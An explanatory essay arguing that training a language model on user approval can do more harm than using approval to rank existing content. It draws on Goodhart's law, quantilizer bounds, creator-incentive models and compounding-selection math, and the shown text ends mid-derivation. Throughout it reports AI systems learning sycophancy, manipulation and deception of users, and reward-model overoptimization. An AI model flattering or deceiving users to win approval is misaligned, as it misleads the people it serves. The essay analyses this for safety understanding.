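# Why optimizing for approval can be more dangerous when a model writes the content than when it selects it

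## How recommenders and chatbots use approval

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that scores the items in an existing collection, its catalogue, for a particular user and shows the ones with the best scores. The catalogue might be the videos on YouTube, the films on Netflix or the posts in a Facebook feed. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a generator, a system that writes its own output instead of selecting it from a catalogue. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece. Companies tune both recommenders and chatbots on approval signals, which are user reactions such as clicks, watch time, thumbs-up ratings and return visits.

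An approval signal is a proxy for the benefit a user actually gets, which nobody can log directly. In an essay on aligning recommenders with user values, Vendrov and Nixon argue that clicks, time spent and daily active users correlate only weakly with what users care about. They later added a note that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders is weak. The concern is that the same imperfect signal can do more harm in a generator, because a generator tuned on it learns to write content that wins approval without benefiting the user, whereas a recommender picks badly from things people have already made.

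### One video and one reply

Suppose a woman opens a video app. A model predicts how long she would watch each of many candidate videos, and the app shows her the one with the highest prediction, a ten-minute video on back pain. She watches nine minutes of it. The app logs this, and the next round of training raises the video's score for her and for people with similar histories. *Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop in general terms. The system ranks human-made items, recommends the top ones, and uses feedback such as clicks and context such as interaction time to improve later rankings. The loop changes how the video is ranked but does not edit the video itself.

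Later she tells a chatbot that her back has hurt for three weeks and asks whether she can keep running. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text and draws one, so the same question could get a different reply tomorrow. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible replies in a situation. This time it praises her determination and tells her that running is probably fine, and she presses thumbs-up.

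If the company trains on that rating, the training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make similar replies more likely. The rating does not distinguish between a reply that is correct about backs and one that is warm, confident and on her side, so the training may reinforce either quality. The change also affects people who have never seen the reply, because everyone who uses the model gets text from the same weights.

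### The two objectives

Write C for the catalogue, u for the user and A(u, i) for the approval that the recommender predicts if it shows item i to u. The recommender's rule is:

choose i in C to maximize A(u, i)

The recommender picks the existing item with the highest predicted approval. Working systems show a list, combine several predictions and add rules for variety, but they still choose from C, and feedback changes A.

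For the generator, write x for a prompt, y for a reply, θ for the weights, π(y | x) for the policy that those weights produce, and r(x, y) for the score that a reply earns. Training then solves a different problem:

choose θ to maximize the average of r(x, y), with prompts x from a training set and replies y sampled from π(y | x)

Training adjusts the weights to raise the average score of the text the model tends to write. C no longer appears. The average is over replies the model writes with its current weights, so those replies change as the weights change.

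The score r usually comes from a reward model, because people cannot rate all the replies that a model samples in training. A reward model learns from past feedback to predict how much approval a reply will get, and developers use that prediction as the training score. The essay *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) traces the mass appeal of machine-made art directly to this step. Using a reward model also adds a second source of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish the gap between the reward model and the ratings from the gap between the ratings and what people intend. The woman's thumbs-up shows the second gap, because even a perfect prediction of her rating would be a poor guide to what helps her back.

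Approval training starts from a reference model, which has learned from existing text or from human demonstrations and has not yet met the reward model. To say how far training has moved the policy from this starting point π₀, researchers use KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all replies y of π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero if the two policies agree on every reply. If the reference model would write some reply once in a thousand attempts and the trained model writes it every time, the divergence on that prompt is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The divergence measures only how far the trained policy has moved from the reference. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can move a long way without gaining any reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

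### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general name for trouble with proxies. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to steer the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds. The regressional and extremal kinds matter most for comparing models that select content with models that write it.

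Regressional Goodhart is the cost of choosing by an inexact measure: whoever picks the highest score also picks, in part, the luckiest error. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, to take the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get very tall players who are on average less good than their height suggested. The size of the disappointment is easy to work out in the simplest case. Let the proxy equal the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true value of an item with proxy score s is then

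s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

If the items' true value and the error in their scores have equal variances, an item that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average. Items with higher scores are still better on average, so picking the top-scoring item is the right policy.

Extremal Goodhart, a more serious problem, occurs when optimization pushes the proxy into a region where nobody has checked how it relates to the true value. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy then learns to write long answers where two sentences would do. Gao and colleagues report this problem in their experiments.

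Gao and colleagues also ran a test that helps tell the two kinds apart. Because measuring true value with human judges is expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the score being optimized kept rising. Well-behaved regressional noise cannot produce that fall, and they attributed it mainly to the extremal kind. Since a model stood in for people, the experiment shows only the first layer of error, the one between a reward model and its labels.

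The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the proxy as the sum of the goal and an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If they follow a power law and extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so choosing a higher score there tends to give a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies these effects without assuming that the error is independent of the goal. That assumption is doubtful for approval signals, since what pleases people and what helps them have causes in common.

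### The argument in four premises

With these pieces, the case for treating generators as the more dangerous of the two runs as follows.

1. Every proxy for the user's benefit has errors.
2. Errors do harm when the system can reach outputs that score high on the proxy and low on the true value.
3. A recommender can reach only what is in its catalogue.
4. Approval training can carry a generator to text that nobody has written, including text that scores high because of the errors.

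The same flawed approval signal can cause harm in a generator that it could not cause in a recommender. One reason is that a recommender's catalogue of written items is a subset of all possible text, so the highest approval score in the catalogue can never exceed the highest score over all text.

The arithmetic does not establish whether a generator's extra reach is harmful. Nearly every chatbot reply is new text, and most of it is harmless. Wang and colleagues consider the catalogue's limits a defect, because existing items may not meet a user's needs and a generator could create one that does. The extra reach is a benefit if the text outside the catalogue that scores highest on the proxy is also good for the reader. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, which is an empirical matter.

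The third premise doesn't make recommenders safe either, because catalogues already hold plenty of items that draw approval and do little good. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds it plausible that angry posts and clickbait spread partly because recommenders learn to recognize them and rank them higher, though network effects and audience demand probably contribute too. Catalogues also change as creators adapt to what the rankings favour, so the third premise is strictly true only at the moment of choice.

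There is direct evidence for the fourth premise, so far mostly from the laboratory. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom could be won over by harmful or deceptive replies. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. BusinessGhana's *How AI chatbots keep you chatting* reports that OpenAI has said it may have relied too heavily on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data before an April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear.

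Chatbots may be less dangerous than this comparison suggests, for three reasons. Users can tell a chatbot what they want in words, which conveys much more than a click, so the chatbot may have a better proxy for their preferences. Developers often score each reply on its own during training, so the model gets no credit for bringing a user back the next day. They can also add a penalty on KL divergence to the training score, which keeps the model close to its reference model, and so to the kind of text people write.

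### Two meanings of "generative recommender"

Engineers now build many recommenders, called generative recommenders, on the same kind of model that powers chatbots. The third premise usually still holds for them, because in the most common design the model writes only the identifier of an item that already exists. In *HASTE* (2026), a paper on training such systems, each item in the catalogue has a semantic ID, a short string of codes derived from a description of its meaning. The model reads the user's history and generates the four codes of a recommended item one at a time, and the software then looks up the matching item. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) describes the lookup as a dictionary from codes to items.

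The procedure is like finding a book by its shelfmark, where the first code gives the general area and each later one narrows the search. A system that works by eliminating items is selecting content, whatever its architecture. In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Junting Wang (2026) measured this narrowing in TIGER, the system that *Where Reasoning Matters* (2026) credits with pioneering the approach. Only 29.9% of the held-out target items that were plausible recommendations at the start were still available after the last code.

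*Generative Recommendation* uses the other meaning. It proposes GeneRec, a system in which an "AI editor" reworks existing items for a particular user and an "AI creator" makes new ones. The results can go straight to the user or into the catalogue, where they compete with human work. Clicks and written instructions both guide what the system makes. Because GeneRec generates content and uses an approval signal, the four premises fully apply to it.

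Some systems fall between selecting content and writing it. A language model that recommends hotels in free text may name one that does not exist; *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (2025) gives the invented "PalmSky Beach Resort" as an example. Other systems select a real item from a catalogue but write the accompanying text themselves, so the catalogue does not limit what the text says. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an uplifting caption to a picture of used syringes and got a slogan about a cleaner, healthier planet that did not mention syringes.

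### Who has drawn the contrast

The argument does not seem to have originated in any single text, but parts of it appear in several, usually for other purposes. In 2023, Wang and colleagues contrasted ranking content with creating it, and treated the difference as a commercial and technical opportunity. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) neutrally described the move from retrieving items to generating content, and asked whether the technology could be used to build recommenders that persuade users toward certain items or toward their own goals.

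*Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) comes closest to a warning. It says that ordinary recommenders mainly filter and rank existing content, while generative ones can write something new for one person, and it expects the result to be far more persuasive because it can play on that person's interests and vulnerabilities. This argument depends on personalization, whereas the four premises depend on errors in the approval signal. Herlihy and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, focus on product harms. They list the unrestricted output space of generative models among the sources of new risk, and separately blame training on human preferences for habits such as answering confidently when the user's wishes are unclear.

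## What a recommender can choose, and how it changes what people make

### What a fixed catalogue guarantees

If the catalogue never changes, the risk to the woman with the bad back depends on how many of its videos are harmful and how strongly the ranking favours them. A result from work on cautious decision rules limits that risk. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which draws at random from the top-scoring share of some base set of options, such as the things a person might ordinarily do. An ordinary optimizer would take the option with the highest score. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that drawing from the top 10% does on average at most ten times as much harm as drawing from the whole set, and drawing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. The limit holds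 however badly the score reflects the harm.

For a catalogue the proof is short. Let N be the number of items and c the share of them that is harmful. The system keeps the fraction q with the highest predicted approval and picks one of those at random. It keeps qN items, and at most cN of them can be harmful, because the catalogue holds no more than that. So:

share of harmful picks ≤ c / q

If one video in 10,000 is harmful and the app picks at random from the top 1%, at most 1% of its picks are harmful. If it picks from the top 0.01%, all of its picks could be harmful.

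This is a worst case, and the picks reach it only if every harmful video outscores every harmless one. If harm is unrelated to predicted approval, the harmful share stays at one in 10,000 however narrowly the recommender selects. But a platform that wants a guarantee has to plan for the worst case, and real recommenders select far more narrowly than 1%. Suppose a service has 100 million videos and fills a feed of 20 from the top of its ranking. With c at one in 10,000, its catalogue holds 10,000 harmful videos, so the limit allows the whole feed to be harmful. To restore the 1% guarantee, the service would have to pick at random among its top million videos, which would ignore most of the information in the ranking.

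Taylor's other results, as summarized in *when to use quantilization*, explain why no cleverer rule avoids this trade-off. If a rule puts much more weight on some option than the base set does, the hidden loss could be in exactly that option. A pure maximizer puts all its weight on one option, and in general its loss has no limit. A recommender that shows the top-scoring item is a pure maximizer over its catalogue. Its loss is limited only because the catalogue is finite, so it can do no worse than show the worst item anyone has uploaded.

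MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a feed is a long series of picks. If each of five picks comes at random from the top 10%, any particular run of five top videos becomes 100,000 times as likely as it would be under random draws from the whole catalogue. The c/q limit still holds on average for each pick, which is enough if harm adds up item by item. But the harm may come from the run itself, as when five videos in a row tell the woman that doctors are lying to her.

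A recent experiment illustrates what ranking can do with a fixed list of videos. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used the YouTube viewing records of American adults to reconstruct the 30 videos that the sidebar offered after each video watched. They then asked three language models to reorder those 30. When told only to match the viewer's recent history, two of the models moved conspiratorial or extremist videos up the list for people whose histories already contained such videos. The third model, which declined most of the openly partisan requests, did not do this when given the same instruction. Adding an instruction to broaden the list and demote extreme material substantially reduced exposure to these videos with all three models.

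The size of these effects is uncertain because the human verdict matched the automatic label for only 62% of the videos flagged as problematic. Ghasemian and colleagues also say the wider evidence on whether recommenders cause such harm is mixed, and cite recent audits of YouTube that found no extremist "rabbit holes".

None of the three models could show a video outside the 30. For a large catalogue, the only guarantee left is that the recommender cannot show a video nobody has made.

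### How ranking reaches the catalogue

Catalogues change partly because of how recommenders rank items, since what the ranking promotes now affects what is on offer next year. Anyone who claims that recommenders "only select" has to address this.

Suppose the video app starts to rank by watch time. Creators can see from their statistics which videos the new rule promotes, and more views bring them more advertising money. A physiotherapist who posts a careful four-minute video on back pain earns little from it. A rival who spends fifteen minutes promising a cure that doctors hide earns more, so he makes another video like it. The physiotherapist pads her next video or stops posting, and newcomers copy the rival. The platform then retrains its ranker on viewers' reactions to a catalogue with more hidden-cure videos, and the cycle repeats. The error in the approval signal has changed what people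 can watch, even though the platform made none of the videos.

Researchers at Google have argued for some years that recommenders should take this loop into account. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) point out that a recommender's benefit to its users depends on what creators make. Yet most recommenders optimize each recommendation for the user who receives it and ignore its effect on everyone else.

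*Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version by the same three researchers, gives a small example of how this goes wrong. Two creators serve eight users. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who draws fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. If the recommender gives each user the best match, the second creator gets three viewers and quits, and those three users are left with only the first creator from then on. If the recommender had also sent the second creator one user who only slightly preferred the first, both creators would have stayed and total benefit would have been higher. Ranking shrinks the catalogue in this example even though there is no clickbait and the proxy has no error, since the researchers assume that the recommender knows exactly what each user values.

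Boutilier and colleagues also imagine an "omnipotent" recommender that could make any creator produce any item, and would use this power to maximize the total benefit to users. They acknowledge that no real recommender can do this, because creators have their own skills, interests, costs and beliefs, and a platform can only offer them incentives. In a footnote they add that a recommender might one day generate some content itself. A model that writes content comes close to the omnipotent recommender, since no independent person has to agree to write it. This power benefits users in the thought experiment only because the researchers equate the recommender's score with the user's benefit. If the score were an approval signal instead, the same power would also move content toward what the signal overrates.

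### A model of creators competing for engagement

How far incentives alone can push human creators is a question for game theory. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model a platform with two or more creators who each make one item. Every creator decides how much quality to put into the item and how much gaming, which covers clickbait, provocation and anything else that raises engagement while making the item worse for the user. In their simplest case:

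engagement = quality + gaming

benefit to the user = quality − gaming / t + α

cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and γ (at least 0 and less than 1) is the cost of gaming relative to quality. The user would refuse any item that left them worse off than watching nothing, so the platform shows the item with the highest engagement among the rest. All creators pay their costs, but only the one whose item is shown earns 1. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no creator can gain by changing theirs alone.

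Suppose there are two creators, t = 1, α = 1, and gaming takes no effort (γ = 0). Each creator adds gaming until the user is just willing to watch, so gaming equals quality plus 1. The item with higher quality then wins, and in equilibrium each creator picks a quality level at random between 0 and 1. The item the user sees has an average quality of 2/3 and an average gaming level of 5/3, and its benefit to the user is exactly zero. If the platform recommended at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or gaming, and the user would get a plain item with a benefit of 1. Engagement ranking therefore raises quality but leaves the user worse off. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and α is positive, engagement ranking always leaves them strictly worse off than random recommendation.

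Making gaming take more effort does not fix this. If γ rises from 0 to 0.5 in the same example, the average quality of the item shown falls from 0.67 to about 0.14, because creators must now put into gaming the effort they would have put into quality. The user's benefit rises only to about 0.08, still far below 1. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform may improve quality by publishing its ranking rule, since creators then waste less effort working out how to game it.

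They also show that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality once creators respond, although on any fixed set of items it produces the most by definition. Their proof assumes users have many different tolerances for gaming, so each creator can realistically win over only one small group and invests very little. A platform that tests its ranking rule only on today's catalogue would miss this effect.

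In Immorlica and colleagues' model, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality when users are all alike. With two kinds of users, it serves them better than random recommendation in some of the paper's examples and worse in others.

The model assumes that users judge an item's benefit correctly before they watch it, so no item can leave them worse off than watching nothing. Someone who believes a false promise about her back can end up worse off, so the model probably understates the harm from deceptive content. The model also assumes that creators care only about appearing in the feed. Many real creators care about other things too, so it probably overstates how far they would go to get into it.

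### What engagement ranking amplified on Twitter

The best field evidence here concerns the selection step. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed of the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from followed accounts. Participants then rated all the tweets in mixed order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author seemed to express, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the author's leaning and hostility to the other side. The researchers had registered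 their main hypotheses in advance.

The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking relative to the newest-first feed, in standard deviations of the newest-first ratings.

| What participants rated | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or the author's | +0.24 |
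| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was therefore a fair proxy for people's preferences overall but a bad one for politics. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those the ranking chose. They liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the newest-first timeline, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

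Milli and colleagues also rebuilt each person's feed from the roughly twenty tweets they had rated, ordering them by what the person said they wanted. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Using stated preferences as a better approval signal removed some of the harm but may have made feeds more one-sided.

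The study provides little evidence about how ranking changes what people write, because it took only one snapshot. Milli and colleagues list this among its limitations. By 2023, people had been writing tweets for years on a site that rewarded engagement, so the newest-first feed may already have contained angrier tweets than it would have without the ranking. In that case the comparison understates the total effect. By contrast, a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on users' hostility to political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. But that design cannot detect a change in what everyone posts either, because people with and without the algorithm read from the same pool of posts.

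Immorlica and colleagues used survey data from the same Twitter project to test their model's prediction that gaming and quality rise together. In tweets rated by 1,730 participants, they used the author's anger to measure gaming and the number of likes to measure quality. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the newest-first feed, where it disappeared for non-political tweets. Likes are a poor measure of quality here because they are themselves an approval signal, and angry tweets may simply get more of them. The data fit the model but give little reason to prefer it to simpler explanations.

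### Creators and direct training compared

Approval training shapes content directly, and a recommender can do so indirectly through creators' incentives. This weakens the argument's third premise, that a recommender can reach only what is in its catalogue. The indirect influence differs from direct training in several ways that affect how far and how fast content can change.

A recommender changes what people make more slowly than approval training changes what a model writes. After a platform changes its ranking, creators have to notice, make something new and post it, and viewers have to react before the platform can learn from the result. In approval training, the model's replies go straight to the reward model. The delay gives journalists, moderators and creators time to notice a bad trend. But the effects of a ranking change are also harder to reverse. A developer that dislikes the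 result of an update can go back to the previous weights, while a platform that corrects its ranking still has the old videos and creators whose income depends on making more like them.

Each item also costs a human creator more than it costs a model in training. The creator bears that cost before knowing whether the item will find an audience, which is why the Immorlica model includes cost. This limits how many variations a creator can try. A model in training can write many replies to the same prompt for little more than the cost of computing time. The total amount of selection on each side, measured in nats, depends on more than the number of items, but being able to try many variations at low cost clearly helps a system find the errors in its proxy.

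Human creators also have aims of their own. The physiotherapist may refuse to promise a miracle cure, even if it would increase watch time, because she knows the promise is false or because her patients and colleagues would see it. In approval training, the reference model and the developer's instructions may restrain the text, but no person decides whether the extra approval justifies a false sentence. Independent aims don't always help, because some creators are propagandists or swindlers, and some of them want things that are worse for the audience than anything a click-trained model would happen to produce.

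Liability follows from authorship. When someone uploads a fraudulent video under their own name or account, a victim or regulator has someone to pursue, and the platform can close the account. A chatbot's reply has no human author, so the company that trained or deployed the model is probably responsible, if anyone is. How courts will divide that responsibility is less settled. Having no uploader to blame could make generators safer in one respect, because it gives the company more reason to check what its model writes.

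### When creators write with language models

All four of these differences depend on a person making the item, but creators increasingly use language models and image or video generators to do that work. Several theoretical models of platform economics from 2026 try to work out the consequences. They show which way incentives push but provide little evidence of how strongly.

Generative AI most plainly changes what people make by lowering production costs. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a creator who uses AI pays only a fraction of the human production cost, and the item may draw more or less engagement than a human-made one, depending on the tool and the setting. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) finds that once every creator has access to a generative model, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand in equilibrium under the payment schemes it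 considers. Some creators may be indifferent, so the result does not imply that human work disappears. In *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), creators are also tempted to free-ride, because a language model that learned from other people's work lets them post something acceptable with less effort.

The example with two creators and free gaming shows why lower costs need not help the audience. Suppose AI tools make quality ten times cheaper to produce and competition otherwise stays the same. Creators now compete at quality levels between 0 and 10. The item the user sees has an average quality of 6⅔ and an average gaming level of 7⅔. The videos are much better, but the tricks in them are also much stronger, so the user's benefit is still zero.

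Lower costs may also break the selection step. Many video platforms test a new upload on a small audience and show it to larger ones if it does well. *After One-Click Video* (2026) simulates a year on such a platform, varying only the factor by which AI multiplies creators' output. Above a factor of three to five, the trial audiences no longer pick out the good videos, and users and advertising revenue decline while the platform's costs grow. According to the paper, the effort of making a video used to act as a first filter, before the platform did any sorting. The simulation is a demonstration, so its threshold is not a forecast for any real site. The paper also cites a 2022 report that a well-known creator's pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more creators shared one platform's fixed fund. Lower pay per view gives creators another reason to make cheaper videos.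 A flood of careless items raises c in the c/q limit, so the same selection rule gives a weaker guarantee.

Delays shrink for the same reason costs do. A creator with a video generator can copy a successful format on the day it succeeds. The creator's judgment also has less influence, at least when people post what a model wrote without reading it closely. Liability changes least because someone still owns the account, although an operator with hundreds of disposable accounts loses less when the platform closes one.

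A creator who automates everything still differs from a company that trains a chatbot on approval, because the platform's clicks do not adjust the weights of the creator's model. Suppose a creator generates fifty titles for a video, tries them all and keeps the one with the most clicks. This is best-of-n selection, which means drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The creator then uses the same unchanged model for the next video. A company that trains its own ad-writing model on clicks removes this difference too.

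## How training on approval changes what a model writes

When a company trains its ad-writing model on clicks, the titles that get the most clicks change the model's weights. The model then writes more titles like them, and the next round of training favors the most clicked of those. This doesn't happen with a recommender that re-ranks a catalogue of videos, because re-ranking doesn't change the videos.

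### The training loop

In its usual form, approval training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each reply.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The model writes new replies with the adjusted weights, and the cycle repeats.

It is unclear from the score which features of a reply raised it, so step 3 reinforces all of them. Over thousands of replies, training reinforces features unrelated to the score about as often as it discourages them, so these effects cancel out. Features that correlate with high scores become more common, whether or not they help the user.

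Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model's weights using a fixed set of reply pairs that people have already judged. The model writes nothing new during this training, so its new replies influence later training only if the developer collects judgments on them.

The loop can also run without anyone planning it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A dataset called JourneyDB collects only those enlarged pictures, so any model trained on it learns from pictures that users chose.

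### A rare trait over 25 rounds

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's replies have a flattering but misleading trait, such as assuring people that their hunches about their health are right. A reply with the trait beats a reply without it 70% of the time. Let p be the share of replies with the trait. If the model writes two replies and a rater picks one, the winner has the trait if both replies have it, or if only one has it and that one wins:

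share among winners = p² + 0.7 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.4p²

One choice raises the trait's share from 0.1% to 0.14%. A recommender that chooses between two random videos gets the same increase if one video in 1,000 has the trait. Tomorrow it will choose from the same catalogue, so the share will be 0.14% again. It can raise the share by comparing more videos at once, but the catalogue changes only if creators respond.

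Now suppose the company trains the model to imitate the winners. The new model's share is 0.14%, and the next choice starts from there.

| Rounds of training | Replies with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.14% |
| 5 | 0.54% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 25 | 90% |

While the trait is rare, each round multiplies its share by almost 1.4. The first ten rounds add less than 3 percentage points, and the next ten add almost 50. Growth slows near the end because flattering replies increasingly compete with each other. A developer who reads 100 replies before training starts has a 90% chance of seeing none with the trait.

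The example assumes perfect imitation, with enough samples that chance plays no part. A real model might lose a one-in-a-thousand trait because no reply in the batch showed it. Real training also moves the weights in much smaller steps, so a "round" here does not match any fixed amount of training. The example also assumes a constant advantage, which is realistic for a frozen reward model because its scores do not change when a trait becomes common. Human raters, however, might tire of constant praise.

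Raters' tastes could also shift toward what the model writes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this shift in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, if training uses only the outputs that users chose, an output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' tastes eventually displaces all others. Adding enough outside data in every round removes this dependence on the starting point.

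Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of the compounding result, and their equation for two candidates reduces to the formula above. The average reward (strictly, the average of its exponential) rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the long run, the model produces only the highest-scoring of the outputs the starting model could produce.

Two experiments with an image model show how repeated selection can narrow what a model produces. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, it generated 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 for the next round of training. When the score was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to generating airplanes. In the second experiment, the score was the classifier's confidence in its own label, whichever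 class that was. The mix of classes still grew steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The second experiment is closer to approval training because its score didn't target any particular class, just as nobody asks for flattery in approval training.

### Traits that come in degrees

Flattery comes in degrees, and so do length, confidence and emotional warmth. With such traits, training can do more than make an existing kind of reply common. Suppose the flattery in a model's replies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score r rises steadily with it. Ferbach and colleagues show that if raters choose from a very large number of candidates each time, the result of t rounds is:

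probability after t rounds ∝ starting probability × exp(t × r)

If r is half the flattery level, each round moves the whole distribution up by half a standard deviation and leaves its spread unchanged. After 12 rounds the average reply is 6 standard deviations more flattering than at the start. The original model would write a reply that flattering about once in a billion attempts. The most flattering of 1,000 replies from the original model would be, on average, only a little over 3 standard deviations above its mean.

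Training gets further than selection because each batch of replies varies around a new average. Replies that used to be extreme become ordinary, and the new extremes lie beyond them. Similarly, dog breeders who keep mating the smallest dogs get dogs smaller than any in the first generation.

Approval probably doesn't keep rising with flattery, since heavy flattery becomes embarrassing. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) covers this case for the replicator equation, a standard description of a population in which more successful types grow faster. According to the paper, a normal distribution stays normal if the payoff is quadratic, and its spread shrinks toward zero if the payoff curves downward. In a model trained this way, replies would cluster around the level of flattery that raters like best, even if the model almost never wrote such replies before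 training.

Ferbach and colleagues' theorem limits training to outputs that the starting model could produce. This excludes very little, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. The practical limit is sampling, since a one-in-a-billion reply will not appear in the first batch. Training can reach such a reply only through intermediate replies that each score a little better than the last. If people dislike a half-finished version of a manipulative argument, training may never reach the finished version.

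### How a trait spreads to other prompts

A language model uses the same weights to reply to every prompt, so training it on one kind of question can change its replies to others. A recommender also generalizes, but only in its scores, so raising the score of one video about a hidden cure also raises the scores of similar videos.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of spread. OpenAI had trained one of ChatGPT's several personalities, called "Nerdy", with its own reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did.

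OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality. But during training, as creature words became more common in responses with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. This would happen if training raised the log-odds of those words by about the same amount in every context. The words would stay rarer without the prompt, but their frequency would grow by about the same factor.

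OpenAI describes a second route, through training data. Developers often reuse a model's replies in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a later model to imitate examples, so a reward's effects can remain in the saved text after the reward is withdrawn. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

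The reward in this case was a company's score for a writing style, and the trait was harmless. User approval could spread a harmful trait by the same two routes, although some traits may not spread together. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that models represent agreement with wrong claims separately from excessive praise, so researchers can change one without the other. A model that learns to praise bad poems may therefore not learn to agree with bad medical ideas.

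### When approval training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which way sycophancy moves during training. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for approval training with a reward model. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief and count a reply as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. They assume that training reaches the ideal balance between a high score and staying close to the starting model:

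trained probability = starting probability × exp(β × r) / Z

Here β is the optimization pressure, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies to a prompt that are sycophantic. Then:

change in share = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's sycophantic replies, and M₀ is the same average over its other replies. Sycophancy on that prompt rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Across many prompts, sycophancy rises exactly when its covariance with exp(β × r) under the starting model is positive on average, with each prompt weighted by 1/Z.

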